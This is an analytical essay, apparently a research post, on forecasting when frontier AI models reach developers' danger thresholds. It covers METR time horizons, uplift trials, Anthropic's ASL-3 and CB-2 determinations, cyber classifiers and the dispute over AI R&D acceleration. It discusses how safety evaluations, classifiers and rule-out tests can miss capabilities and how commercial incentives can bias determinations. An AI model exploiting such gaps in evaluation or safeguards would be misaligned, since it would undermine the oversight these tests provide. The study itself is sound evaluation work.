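Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% moves the answer down about one row. Someone who thinks the threshold requires 80% success on 32-hour tasks would use the last row, while someone who would accept 50% success on two-hour tasks would conclude that GPT-5 had already crossed it. All of these are defensible readings of "substantially helps experts".

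AI systems reached eight-hour time horizons in February 2026. This confirmed the trend but not the forecast about weapons, because it didn't show whether eight-hour software tasks are relevant to weapons research. The post calls time horizons very weak proxies for biological risk, at best.

Some evidence suggests that a horizon in one field can carry over poorly to another. METR found that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for tasks that involve using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models see poorly. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or roughly two years at the faster pace. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two hours on METR's software tasks but only about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen. Work in a biology laboratory depends on sight and hands as well as reasoning, so capability there will probably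 lag too, though nobody has measured by how much.

#### Real work inside AI companies

METR's measure should work best for software and AI research, since its tasks come from those fields, but even there, benchmark tasks are easier than ordinary work. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do worse on the jobs its employees give them than on the tasks in METR's original set.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from OpenAI and Google to calculate that models complete real internal tasks with 80% success only when the tasks take up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates derived from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine and six hours. Measured by the benchmark, models reached 80% reliability on eight-hour tasks at about the time the 2025 arithmetic suggested, but on real work they were still about five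 doublings short. Those doublings would take a year and a half at the current pace, and longer if Naam is right that horizons on real work are growing more slowly.

The comparison probably overstates the gap. One objection Naam lists is that some of the tasks employees set may be impossible. If more than a fifth of tasks at every length can't be done as described, no model can have an 80% horizon. Naam also had little data from Anthropic, whose models may be better at this work. But a gap a quarter of the size would still be about three doublings.

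METR's November update included tasks that require judgement, which are especially relevant to the AI R&D thresholds. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability for METR's researchers to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, and that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR did rate Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, an improvement on a year earlier, when every model was clearly below it. There are still too few tasks of this kind to fit a doubling time.

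Forecasting a speedup in AI research also requires knowing how people and models divide the work. Someone using an AI still spends time writing instructions, waiting and checking the results. METR's limitations note points out that doubling a model's time horizon doesn't double the share of work that AI does. The model may need help half as often, but its failures are likely to be more complicated and may each take a person longer to fix.

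### A general index and tests of particular dangers

The time horizon is the most popular scale for these forecasts, but not the only one. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. It estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so that models can share a scale even if they took different tests. Scores rise by points instead of doubling, so the formula becomes:

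crossing date = today + (threshold − current score) ÷ points gained per year

Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* ranks GPT-6 Astra first overall with 166 points, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads with 167 and Astra has 164. This makes it harder to forecast when a specific threshold will be reached, because the model with the best overall score may not be the one closest to it.

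Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top two places on the index. But Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when Epoch AI tried them and four other models on tasks from its own work, none met the standard it expects of employees. The index is useful for comparing general progress from year to year, but it is a poor guide to any one dangerous ability, and none of the three developers' policies ties a threshold to it.

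The Virology Capabilities Test is much closer to a threshold. Its multiple-choice questions cover troubleshooting complicated laboratory work with viruses, which depends on practical knowledge that is hard to get from textbooks. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, the best result when *AI and Biological Risk* appeared in 2025, and beat 94% of expert virologists on questions matched to their specialities. Epoch AI considers the test much more informative about real biological risk than two older tests, LAB-Bench and WMDP.

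Forecasters of these risks give more weight to practical trials than to the virology test. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) put the annual risk of a human-caused biological catastrophe at 0.38%. They raised this to 0.7% if an AI matched a top team of virologists on the test, and to 3% if AI passed a set of practical trials, which included helping a tenth of non-experts to make influenza virus. Biologists raised their estimate from 0.3% to 1.5% and 2.3% respectively. The superforecasters, at least, thought the test covered only a small part of the danger. The test mainly concerns known methods, so it is better evidence about CBRN-3 and OpenAI's High level than about the invention of new weapons.

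Hacking is easier to measure, because a computer can check whether an attack worked. Cybench, a public benchmark, consists of security challenges meant to represent real work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on hacking tasks graded by the skill or time a person would need. These measures probably track the lower cyber thresholds fairly well. The highest thresholds are harder to test for, because a test-maker usually has to know the answer to a challenge in advance. OpenAI declared Astra Critical after the model found previously unknown flaws in well-defended software.

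### Testing the method on past models

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested this kind of extrapolation on existing data. They sorted 38 models with scores on six benchmarks by release date and divided them into four groups. They fitted each forecasting method to the first group and predicted the second, then used the first two groups to predict the third, and so on. For the complete methods, they counted errors only on the best models of their time.

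A benchmark score can't keep doubling, because it stops at 100%. Pimpale and colleagues therefore used an S-shaped curve, which flattens at both ends. They tried predicting scores directly from a model's release date or from the computing power used to train it. They also tried predicting a general measure of ability first, and then the score from that. One measure was an Elo rating, as used in chess, calculated from which of two models' answers people preferred. The other, PC-1, is the single number that best summarises a model's results across benchmarks. The table shows the typical error, where 0.10 means ten percentage points.

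| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from computing power | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The best method missed by about eight points. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the best score rose from about 64% in April 2025, when the *AI 2027* scenario came out, to 75% in August, according to a commenter on tdo's post. At that rate, eight points is about three months of progress. That is a good result, but the forecasts covered short periods and there were few leading models to test them on.

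Pimpale and colleagues also forecast future scores, using release date and Elo rating because these were public for most leading models. They predicted that by January 2026 the best-equipped systems would score 87% on SWE-Bench Verified and 66% on Cybench. The best published SWE-Bench result by then was about 81%, which Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The SWE-Bench forecast was therefore about six points too high, which is within the error the backtest had suggested.

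In the same work, results depended heavily on the software around the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the SWE-Bench problems with a simple set of tools, while the best public system using the same model solved 62%. Using simple tools also lowered the January 2026 forecast from 87% to 54%. Safety thresholds concern what a determined user could get a model to do, so the higher trend is normally the relevant one, but even that can leave out better techniques discovered later.

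The backtest shows that forecasters can predict next year's benchmark results fairly well, but it doesn't test whether they can tell which scores mean that a model has crossed a threshold. A comparable test for thresholds would need many cases in which a developer found that a model had crossed one. There have been only a few, and the wording of the thresholds kept changing between them.

### Saturated tests and sudden jumps

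A test saturates when models get nearly everything right, so it can no longer measure progress. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how this happened to MMLU, once a standard test of general knowledge. Researchers replaced it with harder tests such as Humanity's Last Exam, on which the best model scored 13.4% when the test came out in early 2025. Google's Gemini 3.1 later scored 44.7%. Each replacement also interrupts the trend in scores, because there is no obvious way to convert a score on the old test into a score on the new one.

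METR's chart has the same problem in a milder form. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above that length were unreliable. A forecaster that summer couldn't tell whether the best model's horizon was 16 hours or 60, a difference of nearly two doublings, so even the starting point of a forecast was uncertain. METR's November update added much longer tasks to address this, but its figures for how long most of them take people are estimates, because paying people to spend weeks on a test is expensive.

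Having too few tasks can make a test's results unreliable well before models can solve nearly all of it. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks, mainly hacking challenges and machine learning problems, fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models at the time. Solving one or two more of them would have noticeably lengthened a model's measured horizon. AI companies also train their models heavily in these two fields, so the horizon may rise faster than general ability.

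Even with perfect measurements, progress comes in steps. The best measured horizon rose from 5.9 hours with GPT-5.2 to about 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6, so thresholds of 6.5 and 11.5 hours would have been crossed on the same date. A smooth four-month trend would put those crossings more than three months apart. A trend-line forecast can't be more precise than the gaps between models, and a forecaster who knows a company's release schedule may do better by predicting which model will cross the threshold first.

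A single jump is also hard to distinguish from a lasting change of pace. Anthropic's own capability index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay replotted the same points and found that they also fit a substantial jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. If the jump was a one-off, a threshold projected to be a year away at the 1.9-fold rate would be about 14 months away at the 1.63-fold rate. Telling the two patterns apart will require scores from later models.

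## How a developer decides that a model has reached a level

Employees collect several kinds of evidence, which often conflict, and a senior member of staff decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. No test result moves a model to a new level automatically. A forecaster who correctly predicts a model's abilities can still get the date wrong, because the date also depends on how the company tests and how much doubt it will tolerate.

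### From the first tests to the final decision

Anthropic, for example, begins testing a model for biological weapons risk before training ends. It tests several snapshots (copies of the model saved at different points in training), including a version without the usual safeguards, because testers learn little about a model's knowledge when it refuses dangerous questions. Staff also give the model software tools and revise their instructions to it after studying its failures, so that the results come closer to what a determined user could get.

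Automated tests are the cheapest evidence. They include multiple-choice questions and longer tasks in which the model works through many steps by itself. In expert red-teaming, specialists spend days trying to get dangerous help from the model, then judge how useful it was. An uplift trial comes closest to what the thresholds describe. One group of people attempts a task with the model, a control group attempts it without, and the simplest measure of the difference is a ratio:

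uplift = average score with the model ÷ average score without it

Uplift trials are slow enough that the company may have a newer version of the model by the time one ends. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the company ran its trials and red-teaming on an earlier snapshot, then used automated tests to check that the finished model was comparable. Trials are also rare. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one for Anthropic and none for six other developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. However, *AI and Biological Risk* describes a trial of Meta's older Llama 3 model, which found no significant uplift.

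After testing, Anthropic's specialists write up their findings and colleagues comment on them. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, then makes the final decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who decide. Outside testers contribute evidence at both companies but don't take part in the decision at either.

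Cyber evaluations work in much the same way, but testers can try out the dangerous ability directly. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic tested the model's ability to develop working attacks, and the UK AI Security Institute ran its own tests. Nobody can ethically run the equivalent test with a biological weapon, so judgments about biological risk depend far more on expert opinion.

### Failing to rule out a threshold is different from meeting it

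Most of these tests can show that a model is safe but not that it is dangerous. A rule-out test covers a skill that a model would need in order to be dangerous, so a model that fails is below the threshold. Passing removes one reason to think the model is safe, but the model may still lack other skills that matter just as much.

A rule-in test is meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold. It has a higher standard than a rule-out test and requires reliable performance and, usually, an uplift trial. Some tests can rule a threshold either in or out. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out the threshold and a score above 80% as evidence that the model had crossed it. Scores in between required more testing.

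Rule-out tests check whether a model is clearly below a threshold. A company that runs mostly these tests can find that a model is no longer clearly below the threshold, but will rarely have the evidence to declare that the model has reached it. Anthropic was in this position in May 2025.

### Claude Opus 4 and the activation of ASL-3

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, along with a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4. In the system card, Anthropic explained that it had concentrated on rule-out tests. It wanted to know whether Sonnet 4 was below the threshold for ASL-3 safeguards and whether both models were below the one for ASL-4. The main results for Opus 4 on the lower threshold, which concerned help to people with basic scientific training, were mixed:

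| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial on planning | Acceptable up to 2.8 times; significant extra risk from 5 times | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 83% and 72%, with five attempts allowed |
| Virology multiple-choice test | Expert average of 22.1% | Above the line, like the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Questions about weapons | Match or beat experts on more than 80% | Beat experts on 17 of 33 |
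| Four tests of laboratory knowledge | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

Deloitte, the consulting firm, also supplied specialists who questioned the models over three days. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon, but still made errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

#### The uplift trial

The trial was the most direct evidence. Groups of eight to ten paid participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a Claude model without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans.

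The control group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic calculated the uplift, the ratio of each group's average to the control group's, as 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Every participant made at least one critical error.

Opus 4's uplift was about half of the 5-times line, but this gap is less reassuring than it looks because no model could have reached the line in this trial. The control group averaged 25%, so a perfect score would have been an uplift of only 4. Anthropic also expressed the upper line as a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If this means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was also out of reach, since the largest possible gain was 75 points. If it means a score of 80%, an uplift of 3.2 would have been enough, which is inconsistent with the 5-times line.

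Critics noticed the problem at once. *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* quotes the objection and a reply, evidently from someone at Anthropic, that the company measured uplift in many ways and knew this metric was "a bit weird in the way it caps out". In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg asked more generally how Anthropic had reached its conclusion. According to *AI and Biological Risk*, Epoch AI also complained that outsiders could not tell where the thresholds came from or how experienced the participants were.

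Because of this flaw, the trial could never have shown a 5-times uplift, however capable the model. The relevant limit was 2.8 times, which required an average of 70%. The group using Opus 4 averaged 63%, seven points short. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same 63% would have been an uplift of about 2.9 times, above the acceptable range. Anthropic gave a margin of 13 points either way on both averages, so a three-point difference could easily be chance.

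#### The decision

Anthropic decided that Opus 4's result was too close to the threshold to rule out that the model had reached it. It activated ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution and said that it would need more detailed study to reach a firm conclusion. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave the same reason in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, saying that the company was not certain the model posed a severe risk but would act if it couldn't rule one out.

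Much of this was judgement, as the case of Sonnet 4 shows. The model scored 55% and 64% on the long virology tasks, above the 50% rule-out threshold on both, and beat the experts' average on the multiple-choice test. Anthropic still decided that it did not need ASL-3 safeguards, mainly because it was clearly weaker than Opus 4 in the trial and in the red-teaming. That was a sensible reading of the evidence as a whole, but nobody could have worked out the decision from the published thresholds alone.

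#### How Anthropic ruled out ASL-4

Anthropic was much more confident about the higher threshold, which concerned help to state weapons programmes. Its evidence was thinner. It had three main sources:

- A set of questions about unusual problems in harmless biology had no pass mark. Opus 4 averaged 45%, against 41% for Sonnet 3.7. The test's makers expected human experts to score about 10%. Anthropic considered the test too hard to interpret to count as a strong rule-out.
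- On six computational biology tasks, the models were clearly below the rule-out line on four. Many of their answers on the other two were above it, though some models had found answers in published work instead of solving the problems.
- One expert questioned the models over two days. The expert found some uplift in at least one place, but judged Opus 4 to be about as capable as Sonnet 3.7, which was far from the threshold.

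Anthropic's case relied heavily on Opus 4 being similar to an older model it had already cleared. This kind of argument gets weaker each time a company repeats it, a danger Anthropic recognised in its discussion of the biology questions.

The conclusion was still probably right. Anthropic later tested stronger models more thoroughly and found that they also had trouble producing workable new ideas. A later Claude system card lists an uplift trial for ASL-4 and red-teaming with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so Anthropic filled some of the gaps. But in May 2025, the finding depended so much on one person's two days of work that "confidently" was a strong word for it.

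### First claims from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. It had warned in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. On 17 July it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI treated the model as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition of that level.

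An alert from Google DeepMind's early-warning system is a weaker claim. It means that a model has come close enough to a Critical Capability Level that a later version might soon reach it. The table lists the early announcements in order.

| Date | Model | Announcement | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Alert for cyber uplift level 1 | Early warning |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 safeguards for weapons | Precaution |
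| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | High in biology and chemistry | Precaution |
| August 2025 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Alert for CBRN uplift level 1 | Early warning |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity | Precaution |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI's Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | Determination that the model met the level |

The three companies announced concern about biology within about ten weeks of one another. This suggests that they were seeing similar abilities, but it doesn't mean that their models had reached the same level. Google DeepMind could report that its model was still below the CCL while OpenAI, on much the same evidence, treated its own as High.

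Astra is the clear case of a developer declaring a model Critical. OpenAI was able to go from being unsure to having proof within weeks because the danger was in cybersecurity, but a company that suspects its model could help create a new pathogen has no safe way to find out for certain.

### The Mythos models and novel weapons

In its 2026 documents, Anthropic calls its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and its threshold for novel ones CB-2. The company judged in its February Risk Report that Claude Opus 4.6 was below CB-2 and rated the risk from novel weapons as low, "but with substantial uncertainty". It used that assessment as the starting point for each later decision.

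#### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Mythos Preview was a large step up from Opus 4.6. More than a dozen experts questioned it and scored its help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading specialist. Anthropic would have taken 4s from at least a third of the experts as a sign of CB-2, but none gave one. The median score was 2, which meant help that saves an expert meaningful time, and two biologists gave a 3.

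Anthropic also gave ten biologists with PhDs, but no weapons background, up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic scenario with the model. No plan both relied heavily on the model's help and was likely to work. The model tended to favour complicated methods over simple ones and elaborate on bad ideas instead of challenging them. Anthropic concluded that the model made capable people faster but could not replace the judgement that novel weapons would require.

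At the time, the CB-2 threshold covered any model able to "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic acknowledged that, read very literally, this already applied to Mythos Preview and many other models because they made experts more productive. It interpreted the threshold as meaning a much bigger change, like giving a team constant access to a world-leading expert, and said it would probably revise the text to match.

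This reading was defensible, since a threshold that most good research software could cross would be useless. But if Anthropic had followed the literal wording, the same test results could have supported a positive determination in April.

#### Claude Mythos 5, June 2026

The revised wording of the threshold, which requires a model to replace a scarce top specialist, took effect two weeks before Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and its public version, Claude Fable 5, places the model "near the border" of this threshold and calls the judgement much less clear than earlier ones.

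The evidence that the model had reached the level came largely from an exercise in protecting a crop from disease. Six biologists each worked with an expert in using AI models, and all six pairs had the model. Three of the pairs included a specialist in plant disease, but two of the three without one did better than all three that had one. Graders estimated that the plans, which the pairs produced in 16 hours, would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

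These results are striking, but the exercise was very small. If specialist knowledge made no difference, pairs without it would still take the top two places by chance one time in five. The exercise can't show that generalists with the model are better than specialists with it, though it suggests that the specialists' usual advantage had become small. It also had no group working without the model, so the time saved is only the graders' estimate.

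Mythos 5 also outperformed Anthropic's other models on a prediction task from gene therapy research, and several red-teamers said it did work they would otherwise have sought from a specialist consultant.

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below the threshold for two main reasons. The model recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced ideas that reviewers thought were new, and its strategic judgement was poor. It sometimes identified a flaw in a plan and continued anyway. In a separate trial with five three-person teams, every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic also argued that AI models usually perform worse in real work than in tests, and that getting the best results from Mythos 5 still took considerable expertise.

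The argument about real work is plausible, but a company can use it to discount almost any impressive test result, and Anthropic didn't say how much it had discounted its results. Anthropic accepted that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially improve their chances of developing a novel weapon. Under the wording in force in April, that would have been hard to distinguish from significant help. The new text mostly restated an interpretation that Anthropic had already published, so the company did not invent that interpretation to clear Mythos 5, but the model's status depended on it.

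#### From Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5.2

Anthropic also placed Claude Mythos 5.1, the next version, below CB-2. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model probably does not meet the threshold. The review warns that this much testing will probably not be enough for stronger models, especially as companies have less time to test before each release. It recommends more trials with human participants, new tests built with outside groups, and independent risk assessments.

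Claude Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement as in June. Everyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations with beneficial uses in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2. These restrictions do not show whether a model has crossed CB-2, because Anthropic applied similar ones to Mythos 5 after deciding that Mythos 5 had not crossed it.

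### Cyber decisions without a cyber threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, so the Mythos models had none to reach. Anthropic still restricted them, and it withheld Mythos Preview from general release largely because the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and turn them into attacks without human help. A footnote in the system card states that the policy did not require this.

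Mythos 5 was only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, but this time Anthropic had a way to release it. In Fable 5, classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests) detect cyber work and pass it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5.1 then matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal cyber tests, and Anthropic called its overall cyber capabilities the strongest of any model it had released. Each time, Anthropic decided who could use which abilities and never had to announce that a model had reached a named level.

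In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, Mowshowitz finds it odd that cyber risks are still missing from the company's core threat models. He understands the argument that a cyberattack may not be catastrophic enough on its own, but thinks Anthropic needs to deal with the danger in practice.

The omission also means that a list of declared levels can easily put the wrong company first. Astra was the first model formally declared to be at the top cyber level, in September 2026, but Anthropic had described similar abilities in Mythos Preview almost five months earlier. Mythos Preview might not have met OpenAI's 2025 definition of Critical, which also depends on how many well-defended systems a model can attack.

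### What brings a determination forward or holds it back

Developers who act as a precaution sometimes announce a level long before they can confirm that a model has reached it. Anthropic announced ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. In June 2026 it still found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Mythos 5 met the threshold for known weapons, and treated the model as though it did. Mythos Preview had fallen short of one of Anthropic's more demanding thresholds. When PhD-level biologists used it to write laboratory protocols for a known virus, the protocols averaged 4.3 critical errors out of a possible 18, and the threshold was fewer than 1.8.

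Activating safeguards as a precaution can indefinitely delay a firm answer about whether a model has reached the threshold. Once the safeguards are running, the company has little reason to spend months proving that it needs them. Anthropic says that in such cases it may analyse the threshold in less detail, because the answer matters less to its overall assessment of risk. This is a reasonable use of staff time, but it means that forecasters may only ever have the date when the safeguards were activated, with no later date confirming that the model had reached the threshold.

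Being cautious costs money and annoys customers. Anthropic said it had favoured broad coverage over precision in Fable 5's classifiers so that it could launch sooner, which meant blocking some harmless work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that two months later the company cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring sensitive fields such as virology and toxicology. If every precaution leads to complaints from legitimate researchers, a company has a reason to wait for stronger evidence before taking the next one.

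Testing can also cause delays. Human trials may take longer than release schedules allow, and mistakes can lead evaluators to miss what a model can do. Late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's capabilities. Under a strict rule-out standard, a rushed or flawed evaluation should lead the company to take precautions earlier, because it can't show that the model is safe, but in practice staff may fail to see the danger.

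Commercial interest is harder to detect from outside. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic first restricted Mythos Preview to a handful of organisations, then began selling a public model of the same class within nine weeks. New safeguards explain at least part of this change. A positive finding on CB-2 would also have been awkward in June. Anthropic recommends an argument about stolen weights for models above that threshold, and it would have struggled to make that argument because it thought a determined and sophisticated state could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards.

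None of this shows that Anthropic slanted its judgement. It published the evidence against its own conclusion, and it had kept Mythos Preview off the market when no rule required it to. But Anthropic still has an incentive to reach a negative determination, and the person who signs off on the determination works for the company.

An announced activation date may not apply to all of a model's traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a disclosure from the August 2026 Risk Report that the classifiers central to ASL-3 did not run on contractors' traffic until April 2026. Anthropic had first deployed models with these classifiers in May 2025, as part of the safeguards it announced with Opus 4.

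## The AI research threshold and the dispute over when it was met

Outsiders usually learn that a model has reached a level from the company that built it, but for AI research they also have an account from METR, which spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November 2026. On 10 November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its AI R&D threshold. The two accounts describe similar rates of improvement in Anthropic's models, but they don't settle when the company met the threshold, partly because people can reasonably read the definition in different ways.

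### What the threshold requires

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic can meet the threshold through replacement or through acceleration. Replacement means that its models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. Acceleration has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to improve at twice the baseline rate.
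- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or general gains in productivity. Continuing the trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

The baseline is either the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI or the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is faster. This stops the company from reporting a doubling when it has only recovered from a slow year. The other terms are looser, since "expect" allows a forecast to count and "plausible" doesn't require proof of the cause.

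Earlier versions of the policy used a fixed period as the baseline. Under the October 2024 version, the threshold would be met if Anthropic observed or projected as much growth in effective training compute in one year as in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Version 3.0 kept the comparison with 2018–2024, but readers pointed out that the threshold could mean doubling either AI progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified the definition in version 3.1, which it described as a minor change, and the policy now states that doubling progress is different from doubling productivity.

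By version 3.4, Anthropic had dropped the fixed 2018–2024 period. Anyone could have estimated the average for those years from public information, but the new baseline depends on Anthropic's internal records and its judgement of when AI began to contribute significantly to its research. The new baseline is probably a better measure of what Anthropic is worried about, but outsiders can't easily calculate it.

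### Why a doubling means 81× and not 18×

AI progress compounds, so doubling its rate is a bigger change than doubling a year's improvement. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much training compute and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently. Multiplied together, these give an effective scaleup of 9×. Two such years give 9 × 9, so a company that fits two years of progress into one achieves 81×. For a company moving at r times the baseline rate, the formula is:

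yearly effective scaleup = 9ʳ

With a baseline of 9×, a year of 18× would be an acceleration of only about 1.3, because 9 to the power of 1.3 is roughly 17. The 9× is an illustration, since Anthropic has not said that it is its real baseline. The table applies the formula to some of the figures in the dispute.

| Rate compared with the baseline | Effective scaleup in a year | Time to make a normal year's progress |
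|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9× | 12 months |
| 1.3 | 17× | 9.2 months |
| 1.5 | 27× | 8 months |
| 1.9 | 65× | 6.3 months |
| 1.97 | 76× | 6.1 months |
| 2 | 81× | 6 months |
| 3 | 729× | 4 months |

METR calculated the figure of 1.97 from a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. At that rate, the company would take less than three days longer to make a normal year's progress than it would at exactly double the normal rate. No available measurement is precise enough to distinguish the two rates.

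### Why doubling researchers' output is not enough

Doubling researchers' productivity doesn't double the pace of AI progress. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, and Anthropic's example illustrates the steps.

Suppose training compute keeps growing 3× a year. To reach 81× overall, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in a year instead of three times. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, progress in algorithms has to run three times as fast. (Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3 times.)

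Finding better algorithms takes computing power for experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so the speed of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Tripling that speed then takes nine times as much labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and faster progress uses them up sooner. After allowing for this, Cotra suggests that if AI doubles the pace of AI progress, it is making researchers roughly ten times as productive, though the true figure could be much higher or lower.

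Under the same assumptions, doubling output would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of the square root of 2, or about 1.4. Training compute would grow as before, so overall progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast.

The result is sensitive to the share of research output attributed to labour. If labour accounted for two-thirds and experiments for one-third, researchers would need to be about five times as productive to triple the speed of discovery. If the shares were reversed, they would need to be 27 times as productive.

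Anthropic's employees report large productivity gains. The Decoder reports that the company's developers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents, although Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview increased their output fourfold, which Anthropic also thought was somewhat high. By October, employees in informal Slack polls estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast.

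Cotra notes that 12 is surprisingly close to the tenfold estimate. But people voted in these polls with emoji reactions, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence. METR also found in earlier research that developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

### August: "less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August, covering February to July. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with noticeably less confidence. Its best task-based tests had saturated, which made estimates of the pace of progress more important.

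Anthropic wrote in the public report that its leading indicators, which are meant to show a change before finished models do, pointed to an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speedup in 2025, but believed that its models had become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

Anthropic was less reassuring in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR's figure of 1.97 comes from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

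METR said that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The criticism is fair, because a company with an acceleration factor of 1.2 could also have written "less than a factor of 2". Readers of the public report could not have known that Anthropic's own number was just below the threshold.

### What METR found in November

METR's review of the August report covers models that existed on 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. These positions are compatible, because someone who puts the chance of a crossing at 35% can consider it plausible and still lean against it.

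METR's other report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), assesses how fast Anthropic was improving its models by the autumn. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied training compute, staffing, AI use and benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models, which they didn't try themselves.

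METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the team held this view. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. In Anthropic's 9× example, those figures correspond to 17× and 729× a year.

#### The benchmark estimate

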